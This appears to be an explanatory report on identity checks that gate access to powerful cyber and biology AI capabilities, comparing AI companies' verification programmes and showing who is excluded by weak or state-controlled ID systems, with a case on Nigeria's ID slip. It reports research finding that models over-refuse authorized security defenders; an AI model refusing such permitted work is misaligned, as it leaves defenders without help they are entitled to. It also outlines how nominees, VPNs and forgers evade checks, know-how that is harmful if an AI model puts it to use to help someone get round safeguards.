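# Identity checks for access to powerful AI in countries with weak or state-controlled ID systems

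## What does it mean to put an AI capability behind an identity check?

An identity gate is a rule that opens an AI model, or a less restricted version of it, only to users who pass an identity check. AI companies and governments now apply gates to the capabilities they consider most dangerous, chiefly in cybersecurity and biology. Much of the method comes from banking. An applicant may have to show a passport or identity card, receive a code on a phone, pay with a card in their own name, or name an employer who can confirm their work. This works only if the applicant has these things and the company can trust whoever issued them, and in many countries at least one of these conditions fails.

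### One request, two people

PHP, a programming language behind a large share of websites, once had a flaw in bzread(), a function that reads compressed files. The function handled errors badly and could write data outside the memory reserved for it. The flaw is publicly listed as CVE-2016-5399. A security engineer at a hospital might ask an AI model for a working exploit, meaning code that uses the flaw to take control of a machine, to learn whether an old server is vulnerable or whether last night's patch closed the hole. Someone planning to break into that server would need the same code and would word the request identically, and the same answer would serve both. Finding software flaws is therefore a dual-use capability, meaning one that serves both protection and attack, and so is designing proteins.

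Judging the request is an obvious safeguard, and it works better with finer distinctions. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a benchmark of 430 tasks from vulnerable software, divides help with a flaw into three levels, using the PHP case as an example. A security analysis explains the cause and the affected component. A proof of concept is a minimal input that triggers the flaw. An exploit uses the flaw to achieve an offensive result, such as running the attacker's code. A model could withhold the exploit and still be useful to many defenders. But *CyberDualEval* notes that programmers who publish such code use "proof of concept" and "exploit" loosely, and the hospital engineer had a good reason to want the exploit.

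Asking users for their reasons can make matters worse. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that models refused more often when users said they were authorized. The paper suggests that an explicit justification may mark the request as sensitive, or that models may have learned to associate claims of being a security researcher with attackers trying to get around safeguards. The distrust is partly reasonable, since an attacker can easily make the same claim. Unlike the attacker, the engineer has an employer and is responsible for that server, but a model can't confirm either from the text of a prompt. Attackers using tools without safeguards meet no refusals, so the burden falls on defenders, most heavily during an attack, when nobody has time to rephrase a question.

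This is why attention has turned from judging the request to judging the requester, even among people who work on judging requests. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests extending its own scheme so that users get wider access as they complete more verification, from basic registration up to full "know your customer" checks (KYC, the duty of banks and similar firms to identify customers and assess their risk). The researchers do not expect this to remove the dual-use problem. They also mention giving a partial answer, which lowers the risk, is still useful to the user, and does not require knowing who the user is.

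### What the check consists of

"Verifying" a user sounds like one act, but it bundles four steps that can fail separately.

Identity proofing is a one-time check that an applicant is a particular real person. The company compares a document with a register, or a selfie with the photograph on the document. If the check succeeds, the company learns that a person with this name and birth date exists and was probably in front of the camera. It does not learn whether that person applied on their own behalf. Nominees, real people who lend or sell their identities so that someone else can use the account, pass the check because everything they submit is true.

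Authentication is a narrower check, made at each login, of whether the same person has come back. Strictly, it shows only that somebody holds the right password, phone or security key, so twelve people sharing one account could all keep passing it.

Neither step establishes whether the hospital engineer should have the exploit. Someone has to judge that this person is entitled to the capability, based on evidence such as a job, published work, or written permission from the owner of the system under test. A passport is almost no help here, since its holder may have no such evidence and an engineer without one may have excellent evidence. Sometimes the best evidence is vouching, where a trusted institution or person confirms the applicant and takes responsibility for them. Even a sound judgement about the person doesn't guarantee that each use is legitimate, because a genuine professional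 can still misuse access or lose a laptop.

After approving a user, the provider monitors the account for activity that does not fit the application, such as an engineer from one hospital repeatedly asking about the servers of forty others. This can catch users who should not have been approved. However, a single request for an exploit is no clearer evidence of bad intent in a log than it was in the prompt, and once the code leaves the provider's system, the provider cannot see where it runs.

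### What a true name is good for

Knowing a user's real name is valuable for what it makes possible later. It doesn't reveal the user's intent, and many criminals hold valid passports.

In *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed identity checks for customers of cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet. It described foreign attackers who rent American servers, use them for theft or espionage, and then quickly move to replacements. Banning an account doesn't stop such an attacker. Some attackers go through foreign resellers, who hold accounts and sell their use. These resellers may keep no record of their customers, which leaves investigators little to collect even when they have the legal power to demand records.

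A verified name helps in both situations. A ban can apply to a person, who has few identities to use, and an investigator has somewhere to start. Verification also deters people with something to lose from exposure. The deterrent is weak against attackers whose own government employs or protects them, and against anyone who can buy a new nominee for less than the capability is worth. Some people who commented on the department's plan in 2021 said malicious actors are savvy enough to avoid identity checks altogether.

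### Two errors and two kinds of bad infrastructure

An identity check can turn away a legitimate user (a wrongful refusal) or let through someone it was meant to stop (a wrongful admission). Stricter checks usually reduce wrongful admissions but increase wrongful refusals. They can increase both if a company demands a document that forgers can easily buy and honest villagers cannot easily get.

Both kinds of error are hard to count. A company's log records a failed check the same way whether the applicant was a forger or a nurse with a worn identity card, and it records a successful impostor as an ordinary customer. The Commerce Department's proposal would have required each provider to have a procedure for redress when legitimate customers failed verification.

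Where applicants live affects their chances of passing an identity check. Fragile identity infrastructure means registries, phone networks or banks that miss many people, fail often, or can't be checked from abroad. State-controlled identity infrastructure may work very well, with a complete register and a name behind every phone number, but the government can misuse it. Nearly all governments run their own registries, so the concern is with countries where no court or regulator could stop officials from issuing a genuine passport in an invented name or cancelling a critic's card.

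Weak ID systems mainly cause wrongful refusals, because honest applicants lack the paperwork. State control can lead to wrongful admissions that no document check will catch, because the documents are genuine, and to refusals aimed at particular people. Some countries have both problems, and fixing one can worsen the other. For example, a new national database closes gaps in coverage but also gives an unrestrained government a better tool for these abuses.

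### From bank customers to computing power

Banks have had to identify their customers for decades, and this involves more than checking documents. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) lists what US law requires of them: run a customer identification programme, assess risk, examine riskier customers more closely, identify the people who ultimately own a corporate customer, monitor customers over time, and report suspicious activity to the government.

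From 1972 to 1985 regulators did not enforce the reporting duty, and banks largely neglected it. Then a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports and more evasion by customers. People who knew that banks reported transactions above $10,000 in a day broke their money into smaller sums, which lawyers call structuring. How much crime the system has stopped is disputed.

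Egan and Heim proposed extending these checks to compute providers, the firms that rent out the processing power used to train large AI models. They reasoned that training a frontier model takes so much computation that very few customers ever order it, and that providers already count chip-hours for billing. The government could therefore set a threshold at about the amount used for GPT-4, then among the strongest models, and require checks only above it. Providers would identify the company, its directors and its owners, compare them with government registries, and report any that matched a high-risk profile. Egan and Heim also saw an advantage over controls on chip sales, since a provider can cut off a cloud customer at any time but a seller can't take back a chip.

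The US government had already begun planning broader identity checks in January 2021, when an executive order directed the Commerce Department to propose that cloud providers verify their foreign customers. A second order, in October 2023, directed it to propose that providers also report foreigners who train large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The department published its proposed rule on 29 January 2024. Providers would have collected a name, address, means of payment, email address, phone number and internet addresses from all customers, but verified only the foreign ones, with or without documents, until they had "a reasonable belief" about who each customer was. The department left out national identification numbers because it thought checking them was unnecessary and unduly burdensome. The rule would also have let the department restrict accounts from an entire foreign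 jurisdiction if enough attackers operated there, regardless of who each customer was.

Microsoft had called for know-your-customer (KYC) checks in AI, but NetChoice, a trade group that represents Amazon and Google, objected that the rule would deepen the government's dependence on Microsoft, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet. Consultation closed in April 2024. Two years later, Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, still listed the rule as "processing consultation".

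In the spring of 2026, cloud providers still had no binding duty to verify their customers. A fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, criticized this gap that season in *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. The article gives the example of Shenzhen University, which used advanced Nvidia chips remotely through Amazon's cloud. The case came to light only because Reuters journalists went through Chinese procurement documents. To critics who fear surveillance, the fellow replies that know-your-customer (KYC) checks would tell the government who a customer is but keep the content of their work private.

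In January 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the use of chips over a network. The bill was in a Senate committee in March, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data center will use them to provide significant computing power to companies that have their headquarters, or their parent company's headquarters, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The plan to have cloud companies verify each foreign customer has so far not been put into practice.

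### Access for defenders, and a doubt about the model

These schemes all use identity to keep people out. A different argument for identity checks emerged in 2025, called differential access. The idea is that developers should shape who gets advanced cyber capabilities, and when, so that defenders gain more than attackers. Developers would offer weak capabilities to everyone and actively promote them to defenders. Stronger ones would go to users who pass KYC checks, and the most dangerous to a select few under close supervision. For instance, a developer whose model finds complex flaws in code might give it first to vetted security researchers and to the volunteers who maintain widely used free software, so that they can fix flaws before a wider release.

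The best argument for an identity check is that it can work better than offering a dual-use capability to everybody or refusing it to everybody. Offering it to everybody helps attackers. If a developer refuses everybody, attackers can still steal a model, build one, or run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and use without a check, while defenders who obey the refusal fall behind. An identity check can improve on both options without being very accurate, as long as it admits a higher proportion of defenders to attackers than exists in the world at large, gives those defenders access early enough to use the head start, and doesn't refuse so many other people that the loss outweighs the gain.

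Under the managed form of differential access, developers would favour organisations with mature security teams or a critical role. Most small businesses and members of the public would not get access, so some legitimate users would miss out even if every identity check worked perfectly.

It is also unclear how well a banking rule suits access to AI. Egan and Heim deliberately kept their scheme small. They expected it to cover a handful of models, whose developers could afford training runs costing tens of millions of dollars and had already given their company papers to a bank. They left the use of finished models out of scope, and wrote that smaller models with dangerous abilities would need other safeguards. An identity check for using a finished model's hacking skills would face nearly the opposite conditions. The users are many, they are often individuals who spend little, and some have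 never been vetted by a bank. Checking customers on a banking scale is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial firms worldwide spent $274.1 billion on crime compliance in 2022, though it comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services.

The reply about privacy also does not apply well to AI providers. A cloud company can count chip-hours without looking at a customer's work, but an AI provider has to examine what people ask in order to spot misuse.

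A bank can freeze the money it holds for a customer, but an AI provider that has handed over an exploit can only close the account, because it cannot take back the code. A customer refused by one bank will also meet similar checks at the next, because most countries follow common standards from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that the G7 set up in 1989. An attacker refused by an AI provider can turn to an open-weight model instead. A hospital engineer refused by mistake can do the same, but then has to defend the hospital's server with no better tool than the attacker has.

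## What do AI companies ask a user to prove today?

A security engineer who wants one of the strongest models to write an exploit now has to apply for permission. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each run a programme for this. They ask for much the same evidence but differ on whether a person can apply without an employer and what a refused applicant can do next.

OpenAI's programme began as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now called Daybreak. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two levels. Daybreak Blue users get fewer refusals in defensive work, such as analysing malware or checking that a patch holds. Daybreak Red adds models built for cybersecurity and covers authorized attacks, including writing exploits. Individuals can apply only for Blue, which leaves the ordinary safeguards in place on OpenAI's newest models, such as GPT-6.2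 Astra. The hospital engineer who wanted an exploit for the PHP flaw would have to persuade the hospital to apply for Red.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three levels since October. Defense Access covers work such as responding to incidents and confirming that a flaw is real. Red Team Access covers penetration testing (authorized break-ins) and writing exploits. Specialized Access is for teams that test critical systems such as power grids. Only organisations can apply for Red Team Access and Specialized Access, but all three levels include Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's most capable model for cybersecurity.

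In April 2026 Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos to roughly 50 partners, including Amazon Web Services, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, under the name Project Glasswing. It later added about 150 organisations in 15 countries, CyberScoop reported. An independent researcher with a paid account can now apply for the model's successor, so the checks on individuals matter more than they did in the spring.

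### Country, phone and payment

A website can estimate a visitor's country from the network address of their connection. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT or its API, the interface through which other software calls its models, in every country. Daybreak is available in even fewer places. OpenAI tells applicants in the regions excluded from Daybreak that they can keep using ChatGPT, but it does not name those regions. A network address shows only where a connection enters the public internet, not the user's nationality, and a user can change it with a VPN, which routes traffic through a machine elsewhere.

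The company also checks which country issued the applicant's identity document, so an engineer who has moved abroad can pass on location and fail on the passport. In *Organization Verification Policy*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked whether a Russian passport would disqualify its holder regardless of where they lived. No one from OpenAI answered. Another user replied that Russia was not a supported country, but that Persona, the firm that checks the documents, had a category for Russian internal passports.

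According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, most people can use ChatGPT without a phone number, but OpenAI requires one before it issues a first API key, the secret string that identifies software a customer builds on its models. It may also ask for one when a user opens Codex, its coding agent, in the desktop app. To confirm that the user holds the number, OpenAI texts them a one-time code. In twelve countries, including Egypt, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, the code can come by WhatsApp instead. OpenAI rejects landlines and internet-based numbers because it associates them with fraud.

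Typing in the code proves that someone could read messages sent to that number at that moment. The check is more useful for limiting how many accounts a person can open than for establishing who they are. OpenAI's *How many times can I use the same phone number* sets a limit of three accounts per number, so a person who wants 3,000 accounts needs 1,000 working numbers. To use the number as evidence of identity, OpenAI would also have to know that the phone company had registered it to the right person, which it can't easily check from abroad. An honest user also fails the check if the local network loses messages from foreign senders.

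OpenAI does not rely on phone numbers to protect its most sensitive accounts. Its *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) describes a setting that turns off account recovery by text message, because an attacker may have taken over the victim's number. Daybreak requires individuals to use this setting.

Requiring payment lets an AI company benefit from the identity check a bank made when it opened the cardholder's account, and the payment leaves a trail. Individuals need a paid plan for Daybreak, and Anthropic also excludes its free plan. But a successful payment doesn't prove who the user is, because an employer, a relative or a middleman may have paid. OpenAI also states that no purchase or contract guarantees access. The requirement excludes people who have no card that works abroad, however strong their other evidence. Anthropic lets applicants link an account at a cloud provider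 such as Amazon or Google instead of giving Anthropic billing details, but this helps only people who already have a cloud account.

### The document and the face

OpenAI has asked some users for a government ID since April 2025, according to Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*. Under the current rules in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, an applicant needs an original, physical document from a "supported" country, with a full name, birth date and portrait. Passports, driving licences, national identity cards and residence permits qualify. OpenAI refuses expired documents, scans, photocopies, screenshots and digital identity cards. Each person may verify only one account or organisation, and trying to verify more can lead to a block.

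Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* sets almost the same conditions but accepts documents from "most countries". It too refuses digital IDs.

In a typical document check, the applicant holds an identity card up to a phone camera. Software finds the edges of the card, reads the printed text and compares the layout, typefaces and security features with a stored template for that type of document. The software vendor needs a current template for every card it accepts, so when a country redesigns its card, checks can fail until the vendor updates the template.

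For passports, the software can also test the check digit that follows the birth date in the two lines of machine-readable characters on the photo page. It multiplies the six digits of the date by 7, 3, 1, 7, 3 and 1, adds the results and keeps the last digit of the sum. For 12 August 1974, written 740812, the sum is 49 + 12 + 0 + 56 + 3 + 2 = 122, so the check digit should be 2. A forger who changes the year to 1994 has to change the check digit to 6, because the sum becomes 136. The formula is public, so the test catches misread characters and clumsy alterations but won't stop a competent forger.

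Many newer passports also contain a chip with the holder's details and a digital signature from the issuing state, which is much harder to fake. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe camera checks, but neither mentions reading the chip.

Both companies probably insist on the physical card because they check it by camera. A scan can hide traces of editing, and it does not show that the applicant has the original. A digital identity card could offer better proof than a physical one if the company checked its electronic signature, but a camera captures only a picture on a screen. The rule therefore excludes people whose government has issued them a sound digital ID but no card, along with the many people who have no identity document.

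Even a perfect reading of a genuine document leaves the company dependent on the office that issued it.

The selfie is meant to show that the document belongs to the person applying. Software turns the document's portrait and the selfie into two lists of numbers, measures how similar they are and accepts the match if the similarity passes a threshold. A higher threshold stops more impostors, but it also rejects more honest people whose portrait is old or badly printed. A liveness check then tests whether the selfie comes from a live person at the camera. Some systems ask the person to turn their head, and others look for signs of a screen, a printed photograph or a mask. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they may ask for a selfie, but neither gives its threshold or explains its method.

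The selfie step requires a decent camera, adequate light and an ID photo that still looks like the user. Anthropic advises users who fail the check to retake the photograph in better light or try a different government ID. Neither better light nor a different match threshold will expose a nominee, someone who passes the check with their own ID on another person's behalf.

Persona handles the document and the selfie for both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic says that Persona stores the images, that Anthropic staff can view them when reviewing an appeal, and that it shares identity data outside the company and its fraud-prevention partners only where the law requires it. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that OpenAI's decision also draws on other signals, such as the health of the applicant's device, so an applicant with a valid passport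 may still fail for an unrelated reason.

### Business records

For organisations, AI companies check paperwork instead of a face. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a representative fills in a form, Persona emails the organisation to carry out a "Know Your Business" check (the corporate counterpart of KYC), and OpenAI then decides whether the organisation is suitable. OpenAI asks for the organisation's legal name exactly as it appears in official records, its address, and sometimes a tax or registration number. It may compare these with government business and tax records.

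Checking a company against its country's official register works well where a foreigner can search the register online, but badly where it is on paper, is years out of date or spells the company's name differently from the bank. A match proves little on its own, since shell companies have registration numbers too.

For that reason, Anthropic asks for evidence of reputation at the higher levels. A penetration-testing firm applying for Red Team Access can offer a recent credit for discovering a publicly listed flaw, full membership of FIRST (an international association of incident-response teams) or an accreditation such as CREST. A smaller firm with none of these needs a registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent client reference, contract or test report. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check with an independent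 source, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

The rules for smaller firms do make it easier for them to qualify, but they still favour places where security work leaves a public record that a reviewer in San Francisco recognises. Two good testers who learned on the job, in a country where few people can afford the examination fees, would lack the certificates.

The biology programmes rely even more on institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open only to organisations. Applicants have to show who they are, that they belong to the organisation and that they are authorised to apply on its behalf. The research has to fit the institution's mission, and the organisation must report any suspected misuse within 24 hours.

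Access to OpenAI's specialised biology models is even more restricted. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two routes: organisations can apply under a business or enterprise agreement, and labs at American universities can use a separate academic plan. A lab in Nairobi or Dhaka would need its university to have a commercial agreement, even if its scientists were as easy to identify as those in Boston. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a Life Sciences Verification Program for researchers, and approval for cybersecurity does not relax the model's biology safeguards.

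### The security key

Individuals who want Daybreak also need a physical FIDO2 security key, a small device that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. When a user registers the key with a website, the key creates two mathematically linked numbers, keeps the private one, and sends the public one to the site. At each login, the site sends a new random challenge, the key signs it with the private number, and the site checks the signature with the public one. The signed message also includes the site's address, so a signature that a criminal collects through a fake login page won't work on the real site.

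OpenAI requires a physical security key rather than an ordinary passkey, which stores the same sort of credential on a phone or in a password manager. The security key must keep its private cryptographic key on the device, its model must have a current FIDO2 certificate, and it must send signed proof of its make and model when the user registers it. The TrustKey T110 and T120 do not qualify.

Like any form of authentication, the security key does not show who is using it, and someone who has sold an account can mail the key to the buyer. But mailing a separate device for each account is slower than emailing a password. Yubico (2026), which makes such keys, argues that requiring them disrupts the trade in stolen and resold accounts. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its reasoning is sound for stolen passwords.

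In April 2026 OpenAI said that individuals using its most permissive cyber models would need Advanced Account Security from 1 June, and software passkeys were then enough. By July it had decided to require hardware from 1 September, Biometric Update reported. Yubico announced on 1 September that the rule had taken effect for all members, but the help articles OpenAI had online in November gave existing individual users until 1 October. Organisations follow separate rules and can instead vouch for the security of their own sign-in system.

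Applicants can use any key they can buy that meets the conditions. Yubico sells OpenAI users a pair of keys at a discount, and on 1 September it extended the offer to ten more countries, including Egypt, Malaysia and Mexico. Elsewhere, a user may pay full price, plus shipping and perhaps customs duty.

OpenAI does not let an individual begin the identity check until they have the plan and the key, so a researcher whose national identity card fails the check has already paid for both.

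A user who loses the key and has no other way to sign in must enter a recovery code saved earlier and wait 48 hours. Support staff cannot reset the account, and a user who has also lost the recovery codes may never get it back. Anyone whose key setup stops meeting the rules can lose access to Daybreak, and then has to verify their identity again and reapply with no guarantee of approval.

### Who decides, and what happens after a refusal

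An applicant who passes every check becomes eligible for a decision, in which OpenAI weighs the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. OpenAI does not say how much of this review is automated. A rejected applicant may try again only if the system offers another attempt. Support staff cannot change the result, grant access or explain which check failed.

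This strictness can help keep out impostors, who could persuade a support agent to overrule a refusal or use an explanation of what went wrong to fix their next attempt. But honest applicants who are refused also need an explanation and someone who can overrule the decision.

Anthropic gives refused applicants more options. Someone who fails the document check gets several attempts and can then ask for help through a form. Someone whose application fails can reapply after seven days with stronger evidence. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It sets no target for Specialized Access because it reviews each organisation together with the US government.

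An applicant's country counts again at this stage, as a matter of judgement. In October 2026 an earlier edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed reasons for turning an organisation away, including its legal environment and the risk that someone might divert the capabilities or compel access to them. Anthropic can therefore refuse a firm whose documents are in order because of what its government might do. Anthropic does not say which countries weigh against an applicant, or by how much.

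Google offers no route for individuals. *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) announced Google's Fairwind Program in September for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google reviews each organisation's security history and record of ethical conduct, and participants must use phishing-resistant sign-in methods. Organisations apply through the team that manages their Google Cloud account, so in effect they must be Google customers. Google does not list any documents that applicants must provide.

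| | Individuals | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI:** highest level | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
| **OpenAI:** identity | Physical government ID, selfie on request, age 18 or over | Legal name, address and registration details; Know Your Business check |
| **OpenAI:** security | Paid plan, Advanced Account Security, physical key | Own sign-in system; single sign-on compulsory for Red |
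| **OpenAI:** after a refusal | Another attempt only if offered; support cannot overrule or explain | Support cannot overrule |
| **Anthropic:** highest level | Defense Access | Specialized Access |
| **Anthropic:** identity | Physical government ID, selfie on request, account of security work | The same from the representative, plus a business registration number; proof of reputation or expertise for the upper levels |
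| **Anthropic:** security | Paid plan or linked cloud account; sign-in that resists phishing from 15 December 2026 | The same for Defense Access; background checks and company-controlled devices for the upper levels |
| **Anthropic:** after a refusal | Several document attempts, help form, new application after seven days | The same; keeps any lower level it qualifies for |
| **Google** | No route | Background check on the organisation; application through Google Cloud |

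### Failures that users report

In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher at a large company describes passing Persona's check and then being told that OpenAI could not verify the researcher's identity or that the account was ineligible. Anthropic had approved the researcher immediately. A colleague on the same team got into OpenAI's programme after several tries on different devices. OpenAI's staff replied that the programme allowed no retries or appeals.

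Alenezi, who started another thread, *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, looks for software flaws through a Saudi bug bounty scheme, which pays people who report them. Alenezi had tried to verify with a national identity card and a passport about ten times. A user in South Korea wrote that a Korean identity card had failed more than 100 times at the photograph stage. OpenAI's system then refused to start a check, so the user could not try a newly acquired electronic passport. Both users said that their countries were on OpenAI's supported list. A third user had problems on Windows and Android but got through on an Apple device, which suggests that some of these failures have more to do with the device than with the passport.

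These two threads are anecdotes. People who pass the checks have little reason to post, and OpenAI did not confirm a cause in either thread. It has acknowledged one technical error in its verification process, and apologised after correcting it and removing access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts. Their owners had to apply again under the current rules, with no guarantee of regaining access.

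OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish no refusal rates by country for the phone code, the document photograph, the selfie or the final review, so outsiders don't know how often honest people fail, or where. They do publish some successes. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* counts 2,000 approved organisations, and Flynn puts Fairwind at more than 650 partners, but neither figure gives a rate without the number of applicants. A useful table would show, for each issuing country and type of document, how many people started, at which step they failed, and how many passed on a later attempt with the same papers. Many such later passes would suggest wrongful refusals. Persona's records probably contain most of this data.

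## Who cannot pass because documents, phones or bank accounts are missing or unreliable?

Without refusal rates from the AI companies, surveys can show how many people lack the things their checks require. Much of this evidence comes from the World Bank. Interviewers for its Global Findex survey ask people aged 15 and over about phones, bank accounts and identity documents, and *The Global Findex Database 2025* (Klapper, Singer and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers from 2024. The Bank's Identification for Development programme (ID4D) estimates how many people have no official ID, using the Findex answers for adults and UNICEF's birth registration rates for children (World Bank, *Identification for Development (ID4D) Global Dataset*).

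### Counting the people left out

More than 800 million people, about one in ten, have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*. Over half of them are children whose births nobody registered, so the total is a poor guide to who fails an AI company's check. OpenAI, for example, requires individual applicants to its cybersecurity programme to be at least 18. Excluding children leaves roughly 400 million adults at most, and Klapper and colleagues found that 95% of adults in low- and middle-income countries have an ID.

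Other gaps are wider, though some do not affect an application today. The World Bank put the number of people with no digital ID for online use at 2.9 billion, and *Making Digital Credentials Work for Everyone* (Eichholtzer, 2026) gave 2.8 billion. The figure for paper records comes from an older World Bank count, from mid-2022, and is probably lower now because many countries were already replacing those systems.

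| What is missing | Who lacks it | Effect on an application to OpenAI or Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Any official ID | 800 million people, over half of them children (World Bank) | Fails the document check |
| Digital identity records | 375 million people live in countries with mainly paper records (World Bank) | The document is hard to confirm or replace |
| A digital ID for online use | 2.8 billion people, including 1.8 billion adults (Eichholtzer) | None, because both companies refuse digital IDs |
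| A mobile phone of one's own | 14% of adults (Klapper and colleagues) | No phone for a one-time code or a selfie |
| A SIM card in one's own name | 23% of phone owners in low- and middle-income countries (Klapper and colleagues) | None, because the code reaches whoever holds the phone |
| A bank or mobile money account | 1.3 billion adults (Klapper and colleagues) | No way to pay for a plan in one's own name |

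Adding these numbers together would count many people several times, because one missing document can make the same person fail the document, phone and payment checks. People need an ID to register a SIM card in 155 countries, according to *Why women lack ID* (2026), a brief from Women's World Banking, a non-profit that works on women's access to finance. Among Ugandan adults without an ID, 79% told Findex interviewers that they had trouble getting a SIM card, and about half said they had trouble using financial services.

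Adults without an ID are concentrated in sub-Saharan Africa, where about 80% of adults have one. Fewer than 70% have one in eight countries: the Republic of Congo, Guinea, Mozambique, Niger, Sierra Leone, Tanzania, Togo and Uganda. In Niger, 63% of men have an ID but only 43% of women. People without one most often cite the cost, the distance to an office, or a lack of the papers needed to apply. Women's World Banking calls the last problem circular, because an office may require an ID to issue the birth certificate that people need to apply for an ID.

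People commonly use a SIM card registered in someone else's name, for example because they bought the phone second-hand or a relative brought back cards from town for the whole village. In Jordan, Nepal and Tanzania, over 40% of phone owners use such a card. They would fail an AI company's phone check only if the company began asking phone networks to confirm the owner's name, as some banks and payment services do. They can also lose the number if the registered owner claims it back.

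The number of people without accounts probably understates how many can't pay an American company. Klapper and colleagues count mobile money as an account. It lets people store and send money by phone, often without a bank, and about 40% of adults in sub-Saharan Africa use it. Many of these accounts work well for paying a shop or a relative in the same country but don't come with a card that a foreign website accepts.

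### Genuine documents that fail

A larger group, which no one has counted, has a genuine ID that a company abroad cannot confirm.

The checking software may have no template for an applicant's document. The vendor Regula has a database of more than 16,000 documents from 254 countries and territories, according to *Top-Notch ID Document Processing Worldwide* (Kliashchou, 2026), which was written for the company. Nigeria has two passport designs in use, and its driving licences come in six colours for different kinds of driver. The licences abbreviate most field names and have a holographic background that can confuse software reading the text. Applicants can't easily find out which documents a vendor recognises. In the forum thread *Organization Verification Policy*, a user complained that Persona, the vendor for both OpenAI and Anthropic, has published very little about which countries it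 supports and why.

Electronic checks could settle many doubtful cases, but they are often unavailable. By mid-2022 the World Bank knew of about 100 countries that put a chip in their identity cards. Without a chip, the software has to judge a card by its printing. Checking with the issuing office would work better, but 635 million people lived in countries where nobody could check an identity electronically, even face to face. Where a register accepts queries from local banks, it may not accept them from a foreign AI company.

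Some applicants also fail because their documents are worn or expired. Paper documents crease, and many applicants use cheaper phones that photograph them poorly. The rule against expired documents most affects people whose documents expire quickly, such as holders of Nigerian driving licences, which last only three to five years.

OpenAI also lists a mismatch between an applicant's details and their document as a common cause of failure. Arabic names have several accepted spellings in the Latin alphabet, so one person's passport may say Mohamed, their university degree Muhammad and their bank card Mohammed. Software that compares the letters will not match these names, even though each document is correct.

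Some passports come from authorities that other governments do not accept. Somaliland declared independence from Somalia in 1991 and issues its own passports, but few countries recognise it as a state. In Yemen, rival authorities have each issued passports since the civil war began. OpenAI requires a document from "your country's government", so someone other than the applicant has to decide which government that is.

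An identity check can also exclude passports from a government whose legitimacy nobody disputes. Zinc's *What Documents Are Accepted for Identity Check in Nigeria?* says that Nigerian passports do not qualify for the digital identity check used for British criminal-record certificates, although Zinc accepts them for its own identity check.

### Nigeria's paper slip

OpenAI and Anthropic ask for a physical document, but Nigeria's national ID system is built around a number instead of a card. Every citizen and legal resident has to enrol. An official records ten fingerprints and a photograph, and the person receives an 11-digit National Identification Number (NIN) and a paper slip that shows it. The plastic card is optional. *Nigeria*, a November 2025 research report by the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada, found no figure for how many of the newer cards exist.

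*Nigerian president calls for 95% digital ID coverage by year-end* (Macdonald, 2026) reports that enrolment in Nigeria's digital ID had reached 142 million by September 2026, about 60% of the CIA's 2024 population estimate of 237 million. The national statistics office put the share of Nigerians with an ID number or card at about 40% in August 2024, according to *Availability of state support mechanism for individuals without social network*, from the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA). But the identity agency's total at about that time, 110 million, implies 46%.

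Officials and private companies disagree about what the slip is. A presentation by Iwegbu on the UN Economic Commission for Africa's website describes the improved version as a pocket-sized token that people use in place of a card. Sumsub (2022), an identity-check vendor, called the slip a receipt for enrolment, not an identity document. Juicyway, a payment firm, tells its Nigerian customers in *Why Your Proof of ID Was Rejected* that it accepts the card but not the slip. Another payment firm accepts either, according to Senna's *Accepted KYC documents in Nigeria*.

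Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions the slip in its rules. OpenAI refuses temporary paper licences and state-issued IDs, and Anthropic refuses "temporary paper IDs", but the slip, though paper, is not temporary. The decision therefore falls to Persona's software or to whoever reviews the failures. Kliashchou warns that the slips are hard to read because their layouts vary and the paper wears, so many holders would probably fail even if the rules allowed the slip.

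Nigerians can also carry their national ID in an official phone app, but both companies clearly refuse the app version. Since October 2025 a second app, NINAuth, has let people share their registered details with an organisation online. A company that used it could compare an applicant with the government's record, which is stronger evidence than a photograph of a worn slip. Sumsub ranked Nigerian IDs among the world's most forged in 2021, which is a reason to refuse a picture on a screen but not electronic confirmation from the issuing office.

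### Codes that do not arrive

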